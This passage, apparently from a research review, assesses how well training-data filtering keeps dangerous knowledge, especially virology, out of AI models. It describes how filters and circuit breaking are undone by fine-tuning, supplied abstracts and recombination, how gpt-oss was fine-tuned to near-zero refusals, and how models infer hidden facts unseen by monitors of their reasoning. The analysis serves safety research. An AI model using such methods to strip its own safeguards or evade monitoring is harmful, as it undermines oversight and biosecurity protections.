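That figure understates the filter's effect because the same training also improves an unfiltered model. When both models received it, the gap shrank only from 0.116 to 0.091, or by about a fifth. The training probably taught both models something general about ranking mutations, including those in viral proteins, without restoring most of what the filtered model had missed about viruses. On 16 other viral experiments that were unlike the training data, the filtered model closed 33% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before this training. The first comparison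 still matters to someone who only wants a model that reaches a certain level, even if an unfiltered model could have done better.

### Does recovery get easier or harder with size?

As models grew, the number of fine-tuning tokens needed for recovery, as a share of pretraining tokens, fell in Rathi and Radford's language models but rose in the protein models, at least for ordinary prediction. Much of the difference comes from pretraining length, which Rathi and Radford increased in proportion to model size and Maiwald and colleagues kept the same for every model. The share therefore rises in the protein experiment whenever more fine-tuning tokens are needed, but in the language-model experiment only if the number needed grows faster than model size.

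The compute figures for the protein models can be converted back into tokens. The token figures below are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. They are for the tier-0 models and for proteins from bacterial and unclassified viruses, which took the longest to recover.

| Model size | Fine-tuning tokens for recovery | Share of pretraining | Fine-tuning tokens per parameter |
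|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 262–393 million | 0.08–0.12% | 1.7–2.6 |
| 650 million | 918–1,049 million | 0.29–0.33% | 1.4–1.6 |
| 3 billion | 786–1,311 million | 0.25–0.42% | 0.3–0.4 |

The last column shows the trend if pretraining had grown in proportion to model size. That trend falls, as Rathi and Radford found, so the two studies may agree. This is only a rough check, because a small model with less pretraining would also have learned less about viruses, leaving a smaller gap to close. The attacks also differed. Rathi and Radford chose the fastest learning rate for each model, whereas Maiwald and colleagues used the same rate for every size.

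The table also shows that the evidence for a rising share is weak among the largest models. The 3-billion-parameter model clearly needed more compute than the next largest, but it also uses about four times as much compute per token. The ranges for the number of tokens each model needed overlap, so the larger model may have needed fewer, although it needed somewhat more on the mutation test.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising cost of recovery could become a real obstacle for much larger models. It would have to rise a long way, since even a hundredfold increase would bring it to less than $8,000, and the developer's own costs would have grown too.

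### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Developers of biological models already use such filters. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, the larger trained on 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA. The developers left all viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data but kept those that infect bacteria. The models predicted the excluded viruses badly, and the scores they gave mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked. When the developers tried to generate proteins from human viruses with Evo 2, the output was effectively random. They released the models openly with a warning that further training might undo the exclusion.

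Two groups have tested that warning on the 7-billion-parameter version. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned it on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity, which expresses the model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely letters. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random scores 4.

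Evo 2 scored 3.83 on the 12 unseen viruses before fine-tuning and 3.55 afterwards, so it was still not much better than guessing. A control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria scored 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant. On the 110 genomes used for fine-tuning, the score fell to 2.16, so most of what the model learned was specific to those genomes.

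Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies, although it had never trained on that virus. Given one such mutation and one other, it ranked them correctly about 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. A specialised tool was correct 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can get around data exclusion, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a modest gain. They had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model reads at once from a million letters to about 4,000, which may have limited the model's performance.

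In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how far fine-tuning carries over to related viruses. They left one species out of the fine-tuning data and trained on the rest of its genus, the group one level above species. Within 50 steps, or less than an hour on one GPU, the model predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. When they left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, perplexity fell by about 20% in one case and did not fall significantly in the other, even after far more training.

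Longer fine-tuning on a broad set of viruses raised Evo 2's average correlation on viral mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM-2, which had trained on viruses. Wei and colleagues also reached 0.159 without fine-tuning, by training a probe on Evo 2's internal activity with a few hundred measured mutations from each experiment. They take this as a sign that the model had acquired the knowledge despite the filter.

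The probe's performance has other explanations. It was trained on measurements of viral proteins, so some of its knowledge came from the researchers' own data. ESM-2 got no such measurements, so comparing the two is unfair. A probe on Llama 3.1, a language model that was not trained on DNA, did about two thirds as well as the one on Evo 2. The remaining third is evidence that Evo 2 has useful knowledge, but this could be general knowledge about proteins that no virus filter would remove.

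Neither group had an unfiltered Evo 2, and training one would be extremely expensive. Without it, nobody can tell how much capability the exclusion removed or what fraction fine-tuning restored. Maiwald and colleagues designed their experiment partly to allow this comparison, which meant using smaller models. Wei and colleagues add that the correlations remain modest and that Evo 2's current abilities would not be easy to exploit.

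ESM3-open, a protein model trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, has a broader filter. Black and colleagues quote its developers as saying they removed sequences unique to viruses, along with viral and non-viral sequences from an official US list of dangerous agents and toxins. The filtering substantially weakened the model's predictions for viral proteins and did little harm elsewhere. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that testers could often get ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial information about them. This is a weaker failure than designing such a protein from nothing, because the testers supplied some of the information the filter had removed.

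These studies test only predictions about sequences. Maiwald and colleagues stress that no benchmark yet connects a change in loss or correlation to a change in real danger. An attacker would also have to make the virus in a laboratory, which none of these models can do.

### Controlling the data itself

An attacker can restore a filtered model by fine-tuning it only if they have the missing sequences. Those sequences are public for most viruses. In such cases, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a filter slows attackers down but doesn't stop them. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose restricting access to the most dangerous data before it becomes public.

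One proposal sorts biological data into five levels. Level 0 contains the vast majority of the data and would stay unrestricted. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Levels 2 to 4 mostly cover functional data, which measure what a virus or its variants can do. Level 2 is for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, and level 3 is for those that infect humans. Level 4 is for variants that are more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than known natural strains.

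Controls would tighten with each level. For the most sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure computing facility, which would release only checked results and withhold the weights of models trained there. The rules would apply to newly created data, and governments would lift them for any virus causing a serious outbreak.

Bloomfield and colleagues state that the proposal assumes a model needs data of a particular kind to gain the corresponding ability. If models could infer the properties of dangerous viruses from unrestricted data, the controls would achieve little.

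The narrower filters in the protein experiment offer a partial test. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing some virus families mainly harmed predictions for those families and had little effect on the others. Learning about one family was evidently a poor substitute for data on another, which fits the weak transfer between genera in Evo 2. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for data controls. (Maiwald is also an author of the proposal.)

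Their other results are less favourable to the proposal. The non-viral relatives that tier 0 removes helped the largest model most, but the proposal would leave them unrestricted. Functional data also seems to carry over between subjects. Measurements from non-viral proteins alone raised the filtered model's correlation on viral mutations by 0.073, compared with 0.095 for a mixture that included viral measurements. The mixture contained only 13 viral experiments against 122 others, so a larger viral collection might have helped more. But the higher levels of the proposal depend on viral measurements being hard to replace, and here non-viral measurements alone produced much of the same gain.

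Controls on new data also can't withdraw sequences that are already public, including all those used to restore the protein models. They would mainly restrict data that hasn't been produced yet, such as measurements of newly made variants. The researchers trained no 3-billion-parameter models with the two narrower filters, so it is unknown whether larger models would learn more about a missing family from related viruses.

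## Recovery through context, search and harmless training data

An attacker may be able to restore a filtered ability without fine-tuning the model on the removed material. A user can paste the missing text into the prompt or let the model search for it. A model may also regain the ability from harmless data, by combining things it learned separately, inferring a fact from scattered hints, or imitating the output of an unfiltered model. A better classifier would miss fewer documents, but even a perfect one, which removed every document the developer considers hazardous and nothing else, would do little about most of these routes.

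### Answers supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered biology models could use information they had never learned. They took 1,000 abstracts from the papers on risky biology and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about them. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. They tested each model closed-book, with only the questions in the prompt, and open-book, with the relevant abstract added.

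The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap exists because a model does best when it can combine the prompt with its own knowledge. They compare the open-book test to a search engine that always finds the right passage and never returns anything misleading. Real searches are less reliable, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what search would restore.

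A perfect filter would not have changed this result much. The models already knew almost none of the answers, and the prompt supplied them.

Circuit breaking worked better here because it disrupts the model's processing of a subject, whether the information comes from the weights or from the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a model card with scores for the whole set of models, reports that adding circuit breaking to the weakly filtered model lowered its score on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio from 34.0% to 25.5%, which is chance. It also modestly lowered the model's score on the general exam MMLU, from 44.8% to 41.5%. A variant that also trained the model against deliberate disturbances of its internal activity lost only 1.3 points on MMLU, but still scored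 30.0% on WMDP-Bio.

Every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts. This is unsurprising, since fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and the abstracts supply information that filtering removed. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles had been enough to undo circuit breaking in the unfiltered model, so an attacker might need only harmless text for fine-tuning and one relevant paper to give the model afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues did not report testing this combination.

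Prompts can also help a model answer correctly without containing the answer. In a separate attack, the researchers put 16 other biology questions and their correct answers before each test question. The filtered models resisted this better than the unfiltered model but worse than the circuit-broken ones, and models with both defences were robust to it. Filtering did better than circuit breaking, on average, against prompts that an algorithm had optimised to draw out the knowledge.

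### Whether a user who can search needs the model

In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues argued that the open-book result might matter little in practice. If an attacker can give the model a search tool, the attacker can also use that tool directly. What matters is the uplift, meaning how much the model adds:

uplift = what the user can do with the text and the model − what the user can do with the text alone

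The open-book test fits this argument well because its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Such a user would gain almost nothing from a model that read the abstract for them. But for the same reason, the test can't show that uplift is small in general. It leaves out the tasks where help would be most valuable, such as finding the right paper among thousands, combining several papers that disagree, or working out why a procedure failed.

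AI agents do much of this work. An agent can run many searches, read the results, write and run code, and revise its plan without waiting for the user. Someone who could in principle do all of this alone may lack the time, patience or skill to finish. The labour is often the main obstacle for an agent's user, although the footnote gives access to information as the main one.

O'Brien has since withdrawn the argument. In autumn 2026, he wrote that he had relied too heavily on how people used chatbots in the summer of 2025. Although he can write code himself, he gets "tremendous uplift" from a group of agents that automate his experiments around the clock. He now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models. He thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject as well as from learning it.

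His account is one person's experience, and it concerns software. An agent can test software immediately, but it can't check a laboratory procedure in the same way. None of the experiments compares a filtered and an unfiltered agent on the same long task with the same search tool. The filtered biology models couldn't be used for this comparison as released, because they weren't trained to follow instructions.

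Filtering might still slow an agent down. A model that knows little virology may search for the wrong terms or fail to notice that a source is unreliable. The small gap in the open-book test suggests that background knowledge helps even when the model is given text containing the answer, and it could help more when the agent has to find that text. Stronger general reasoning would probably reduce this disadvantage, since the agent could read a textbook first.

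A filtered model's ability to use supplied text also has a benefit. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the model's weights private and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users, such as vetted biologists. The company would have to verify its users and stop everyone else from supplying similar text, for example by monitoring prompts. The scheme can't work for an open-weight model, because its users can give it any text they like.

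Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes another way to serve trusted users, based on the removable modules that Roland and colleagues studied. The developer leaves a module in place for a vetted laboratory and deletes it for everyone else. The trusted version has the knowledge in its weights, so it doesn't depend on a search finding the right passage. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models and is unsure whether it ever will. A version without the module could presumably still use a virology paper in the prompt, just as a filtered model can.

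### Unsafe images made from safe parts

Users can supply text containing information the model lacks. A model may also produce unwanted output by combining things the developer wanted it to learn, and the clearest evidence of this comes from image generators.

*No Safe Dose* trained text-to-image models with 1.2 billion parameters on data containing different shares of unsafe images. A classifier called LlavaGuard labeled about 8 million training images as safe or unsafe. Each model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content such as violence, nudity or hate, and LlavaGuard judged those images too.

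| Training images labelled unsafe | Unsafe pictures, all prompts | Unsafe pictures, ordinary prompts | Unsafe pictures, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% (the original data) | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Filtering reduced unsafe output without measurably reducing picture quality, but most of the unsafe output remained. For the model trained on 0% unsafe images, the measured rate of unsafe output ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, depending on which of four classifiers was used. With all four classifiers, the rate rose with the share of unsafe training images.

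The remaining unsafe pictures might come from unsafe training images that LlavaGuard missed, or the model might have combined safe images, for instance by adding an ordinary knife to an ordinary quarrel. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers rebuilt the training set using only images that all four classifiers labeled safe. This removed 14.7% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, but the unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%.

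The researchers also checked the original filtered set with the other three classifiers. A majority of them labeled only 1.0% of the images unsafe, which the researchers consider far too few to explain the output. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a similar share of unsafe images, 1.2%, raised the rate by four points in their own experiment. Missed images could therefore plausibly account for the roughly three points, out of 16.6, that the stricter filter removed. They are a much less likely explanation for the other 13.6, unless all four classifiers miss the same kinds of unsafe images.

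The case for recombination rests on ruling out other explanations, since the researchers did not trace any unsafe picture back to the safe images it came from. Differences between kinds of content also give it some support. Nudity and sexual content became more common as the share of unsafe training images rose, but hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with that share. A model probably needs training images of naked bodies to draw them well, but it can compose a humiliating scene from ordinary people and objects.

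Part of the ability also came from outside the filtered images. The model reads prompts with a text encoder that other developers had already trained. Replacing that encoder with SafeCLIP, whose training had weakened its representation of unsafe concepts, lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. An ordinary encoder of the same design gave 14.7%, so most of the improvement came from the safety training. Deleting a single "unsafe" direction from the original encoder's output did not lower the rate. The researchers conclude that much of the problem lies in the part of the model that draws the picture, but the encoder could still represent unsafe concepts in a more complicated way than a single direction.

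The training images in these experiments were synthetic, so the researchers repeated the test with 1.5 million real images from the web, again keeping only those that LlavaGuard classified as safe. The unsafe rate rose to 23.1%. The problem therefore isn't limited to synthetic images, but the increase is hard to interpret. The researchers did not apply the stricter four-classifier filter to the real images, which may have contained more unsafe examples that LlavaGuard missed. More realistic pictures may also be more likely to be classified as unsafe.

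The models became less safe after the researchers fine-tuned each one on a small collection of attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers rated safe. For the model pretrained with no images labelled unsafe, the unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The rate rose by only 4.4 to 6.0 points for models of the same scale pretrained with unsafe images, so the gap between the cleanest model and the one with 9.6% unsafe images shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models better at drawing realistic pictures of any kind, including unsafe ones.

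This result differs from that of the filtered biology models, which learned no risky biology from encyclopedia articles. It is closer to that of the protein models, whose predictions for viruses improved after training on non-viral measurements.

Even a perfect filter would not stop recombination, because the developer wants to keep all the parts in the training data. It is less clear how far the result applies to hazardous text. An image counts as unsafe because of what it appears to show, so a rough combination is often enough to produce one. Instructions for growing a virus have to be correct, and a model can't get them right just by putting familiar concepts together.

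### Facts inferred from scattered hints

Sometimes the text left after filtering determines the missing fact, even though no single document states it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) introduced the term inductive out-of-context reasoning for a model's ability to infer such a fact from many training examples and then use it. "Out-of-context" means that the examples are in the training data but not in the prompt.

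In one of their five tasks, they fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code such as "City 50337". If the examples put this city about 5,800 km from New York, 3,200 km from Cairo and 2,250 km from Istanbul, the first distance places it on a circle around New York. The second leaves only the two points where that circle crosses the one around Cairo, and the third picks out the point near Paris. None of the training examples names Paris, yet the fine-tuned model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, such as which country it is in.

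The model did this without writing out any reasoning. The inference seems to have happened during training, which stored the result in the weights, so a developer who monitors the model's written reasoning would see no sign of it. In some cases, fine-tuning worked even when putting the same kind of examples in the prompt did not. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability improves as models become more capable, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complex hidden structures.

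The task in this example is easier than inferring hazardous knowledge for two reasons. First, the model had already learned a great deal about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to the city. A model trained without dangerous virology would have to work out a fact absent from its training data. Second, the fine-tuning data consisted of hints about the hidden fact, whereas in a pretraining corpus such hints would be spread among billions of unrelated sentences.

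Later work has found related abilities, mostly in models that researchers fine-tuned on artificial data. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies inference in the opposite direction, from an observation to its most likely explanation. The researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots but not on any of their conversations. The model could then name at least one of the chatbots when shown its typical replies. *Out-of-Context Abduction* also discusses findings by Betley and colleagues that models can describe a behaviour they were trained to show, although nothing in their training data described it.

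Other work discussed there found that models learn more from sources that the rest of their training data shows to be reliable. This could be another problem for adding false biology to the training data, because a capable model might learn to discount statements that the remaining science contradicts. Nobody has tested this with filtered biology.

Models can also infer missing facts during use by reasoning from what they know. A reader of O'Brien's posts asked whether a model that had never read about bombs could still design a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second. The reader argued that preventing this would require removing much of physics and chemistry from the training data, or weakening the model's general ability to solve problems. The biology experiments tested factual knowledge rather than design ability, so they don't show whether a filtered model could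 do this.

Whether a perfect filter would stop a model from inferring the filtered knowledge depends on how the developer defines a hazardous document. A filter that evaluates each document separately would keep the table of distances to Paris, since no single row reveals the city. To prevent the inference, the developer would also have to remove enough of the hints. In the artificial world of drugs and side effects, however, the filter that prevented the model from working backwards to harmful drugs also deleted useful warnings.

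### Data written by an unfiltered model

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. A model trained on unfiltered data may state hazardous facts in that text, but an ordinary filter can catch them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a less visible form of transfer.

Researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. In another experiment, the teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure computer code. The researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to some unrelated questions.

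The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. It also disappeared when the student received the numbers in its prompt instead of being trained on them. This suggests that the numbers carry traces of the teacher's particular weights rather than a hidden meaning that any reader could learn. Those traces affect a student only if its own weights are arranged in the same way.

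A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same weights, and that the teacher's training changes them by a small amount *a*. For a given input, let the matrix J describe how the model's output responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J*a*. If the student takes one small step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its weights change by:

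*s* = η Jᵀ J*a*

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is:

*s* · *a* = η |J*a*|²

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. If the student starts from different weights, a different matrix replaces Jᵀ in its step, and the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. The result covers only one small step, so it explains why transfer can happen but not how strong it will be after long training.

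For filtering, it matters whether abilities can pass between models as preferences do. Cloud and colleagues showed that an ability can, in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A student network started from the same random weights as its teacher and learned to imitate only the teacher's outputs unrelated to digits, on images of random noise. It then recognised more than half of real digits. Their language-model experiments tested preferences and misalignment, so they don't show that a list of numbers could teach virology.

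A filtered model trained from scratch is probably safe from this route, since it normally doesn't share a base with the model that wrote its data. Work by Lee and colleagues, which O'Brien and colleagues cite in support of filtering, also suggests this. Lee and colleagues trained new models with up to 500 million parameters to imitate models with a suppressed capability, and the new models did not inherit that capability. But the attacks in that work lasted at most 500 steps, so they tested durability less severely than the long attack on the biology models.

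The risk is greater when a developer makes several versions of one model. For example, a company might fine-tune a filtered model on virology for trusted users, then use that version's harmless answers to train a public version that shares the same base. Even a perfect content filter would find nothing to remove from those answers, so the company would have to track which model wrote each document and keep the trusted version's output out of the public model's training data.

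## Filters in use: audits of deletions and developers' disclosures

Most of the filters described so far were built for experiments. Evidence about the filters that developers use comes from audits, in which researchers ran widely used filters on ordinary web text to see what they delete, and from some developers' descriptions of their own filtering. The audits suggest that filters against toxic and sexual text delete many sentences that people would keep. The developers disclose little, and the one published comparison involving a released model found no clear effect.

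### An audit of four filters

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited two word lists and two classifiers. The HateBase list contains slurs. The Shutterstock list contains sexual vocabulary and was used to help clean C4. One classifier is the fastText model that the developers of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, used to find toxic text. The other, HateBERT, is a small language model trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. For comparison, the researchers also ran Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic model called MD-Judge, which are guardrails, models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers while people use it.

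They took 102,727 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and looked for sentences that mention people's gender or origin. At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences, and the researchers compared these with 257,210 that no filter flagged. (The two sets add up to 329,869, although the paper gives a combined total of 308,308.)

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences. They decided whether to remove each one and had the option of describing the harm that might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. If the students were right, the filters' precision was only 11.5% on this sample, but it could be quite different on the whole web, because the researchers chose many of the sentences because the filters and guardrails disagreed on them.

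The students' own agreement helps to put these figures in context. They gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but two people who both keep most sentences will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.46, which implies chance agreement of about 72%. Two people would agree that often if each removed about 17% of the sentences at random. If the students were equally strict, each therefore kept about 83% of the whole sample, no more than the share they kept of the flagged sentences. On this sample, a flag barely predicted which sentences the students wanted to remove. The exact comparison depends on how the researchers combined the two verdicts, and their choice of sentences probably left out many of the clearest cases.

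Dolma's classifier mistakenly flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin off a wart to examine it. A student wanted to keep the sentence because people with warts would lose useful health information. The students kept 76 sentences because they contained practical information of this kind. All four filters also mistakenly passed an advertisement for cannabis gummies, which one student considered a soft invitation to use the drug.

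A sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreign voters shows a problem with guardrails instead. All three guardrails flagged it, but none of the filters would have deleted it. A student objected that removing it would lose a political point of view. Of the six sentences the paper discusses at length, the one about warts is the only one any filter flagged.

The students' judgements were not a perfect standard either. One wanted to remove a sentence promoting webcam performers because it objectified sex workers. An advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad was marked to keep, on the grounds that sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Both decisions are defensible, but it is hard to see how a filter could follow both consistently. The researchers treat the annotation as a first pass, since two people can't represent the range of views on what is harmful.

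They also used the guardrails to look for harmful text that the filters had missed. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of the unflagged sentences (1.5% to 4.2%) as unsafe. Llama Guard flagged most of its sentences for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters was designed to detect. MD-Judge's results are more relevant, because it put 2,948 sentences under a heading that includes toxicity. But the students would have kept nine tenths of what the guardrails flagged, so many of these sentences may not be real misses.

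### Whose mentions disappear

According to Stranisci and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that blocklists of sexual words also remove harmless mentions of body parts and non-pornographic text by queer people and sex educators.

The 2026 audit appears to confirm this. The Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. The other filters showed much smaller differences or none, and HateBase flagged sentences about transgender people less often than those about cisgender people. So most of the evidence that filters flag these groups more often comes from one word list.

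These percentages are also far too high to describe ordinary web text. The researchers say they calculated them on the sentences that at least one filter had flagged. (Some unflagged sentences seem to have been included, since the four filters' rates for men add up to only 77%.) Rates calculated this way can differ between groups even when both groups lose the same amount of text. Suppose that filters flag 20 of every 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. If the sexual word list accounts for 15 of the 20 in one group and 10 in the other, its rates among flagged sentences will be 75% and 50%.

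The most extreme result should be read with similar caution. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. A few websites repeating the same adult advertisement could produce such a high rate, and the confidence intervals don't account for this because they treat each sentence as independent.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), an earlier study, gives a better estimate of how much text about each group filters remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 pages each from the same Common Crawl snapshot. They identified mentions of people in the text and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Each sample contained about 128,000 such mentions, and they counted how many each of seven filters would remove.

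| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
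| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

"Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Within each origin group, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men, and usually more often.

The effect on the whole corpus is small. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the Shutterstock list was applied, which had the largest effect of the five harm filters. The web's existing imbalance is far larger than anything these filters add. The loss could be larger if a developer deleted whole pages, because the study counted only the sentences that contained a flagged word. Longpre and colleagues removed 21% of the documents in C4 when they applied a banned-word list.

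Pornography also accounts for part of the difference between men and women. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, although it was not among the most common before filtering. A developer who wants to exclude pornography would count many of these deletions as successes. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that such deletions are not necessarily harmful, but point out that they make particular groups less visible.

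The choice of filter also determines which harmful text is removed. Of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, profanity-check flagged only 36%. The quality filters removed far more text than the harm filters, but they raised the proportion of harmful sentences in what remained. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that the harm filters flagged. The one based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended, kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. This increase may help to explain why quality filtering made models write more toxic text in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues.

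Neither audit trained a model, so they can't show how the deletions affect one. A model might learn enough about women or transgender people from the remaining text, or the deleted sentences might contain things it can't learn elsewhere. Studies that did train models offer some evidence of harm. According to Stranisci and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that filtering text by identity terms can make a model work less well for the people those terms describe. Welbl and colleagues found that detoxified models were worse at predicting text by and about minorities.

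These audits also provide little evidence about filters for hazardous knowledge. None of the filters they tested screens for dangerous biology, and a biology filter is more likely to delete useful immunology than text about drag queens. For a comparable audit, biologists would need to read a sample of what such a filter removed and decide what they would keep.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can run these audits only when a developer has published the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that developers had become less open about their filters. Early models such as BERT were trained on sources like Wikipedia and books, with no filter for harmful text. After researchers criticised the content of web corpora around 2021, some developers published detailed accounts of their filters, but more recent reports tend to be vague.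 The survey lists ten models whose reports describe no harm filter, including Amazon's Nova, Mistral's Mixtral and an early version of Anthropic's Claude. Google's report on Gemma mentions simple rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality text, but doesn't describe them further.

A developer may have used a filter that it did not describe, and OpenAI's statements about successive models show how hard it is to tell. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists the targets of OpenAI's filters: sexual abuse of children, hateful content, violence, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI used its Moderation API, a service that classifies harmful text, and other safety classifiers. For GPT-5, it named these tools again but described their targets more generally as harmful or sensitive content, giving sexual material involving minors as the example.

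The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it specifies is to reduce personal information. In a summary of the same model's training content for the EU's AI Act, OpenAI adds that it filtered more than 10 trillion tokens of text "for quality and safety". These statements don't show whether OpenAI still filters out weapons knowledge, has changed its method or has only shortened the description.

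The *Beam Model Technical Report* is unusually detailed about data but gives little information about safety filtering. Reflection, the company that developed Beam, reports how much text each stage of quality filtering removed. After deduplication, these filters cut the English web text from 47.0 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. The company also found that a standard set of quality rules would have deleted between 80% and 88% of the tokens in its technical web text. However, the report does not give the amount removed by the filters against sexual content and personal data, or their effect on the model. Reflection plans filters for individual kinds of harm in future models, which suggests that Beam had none aimed at biological weapons.

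### gpt-oss and the missing twin

OpenAI has published more about filtering for gpt-oss, two open-weight models released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI removed some harmful data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before pretraining. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, add that OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They do not report how many documents the filters removed or how accurate the filters were.

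Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. First they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. Then they trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser. The training data included the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry, and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.

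The resulting model was very good at answering written questions about biology but still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's own biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models were about equal on average. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

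This is a demanding test of the released model, but it doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because an otherwise identical gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data might also have stayed below the same level. The browser makes that effect even harder to measure, because the model could look up facts that the filter had kept out of its training data.

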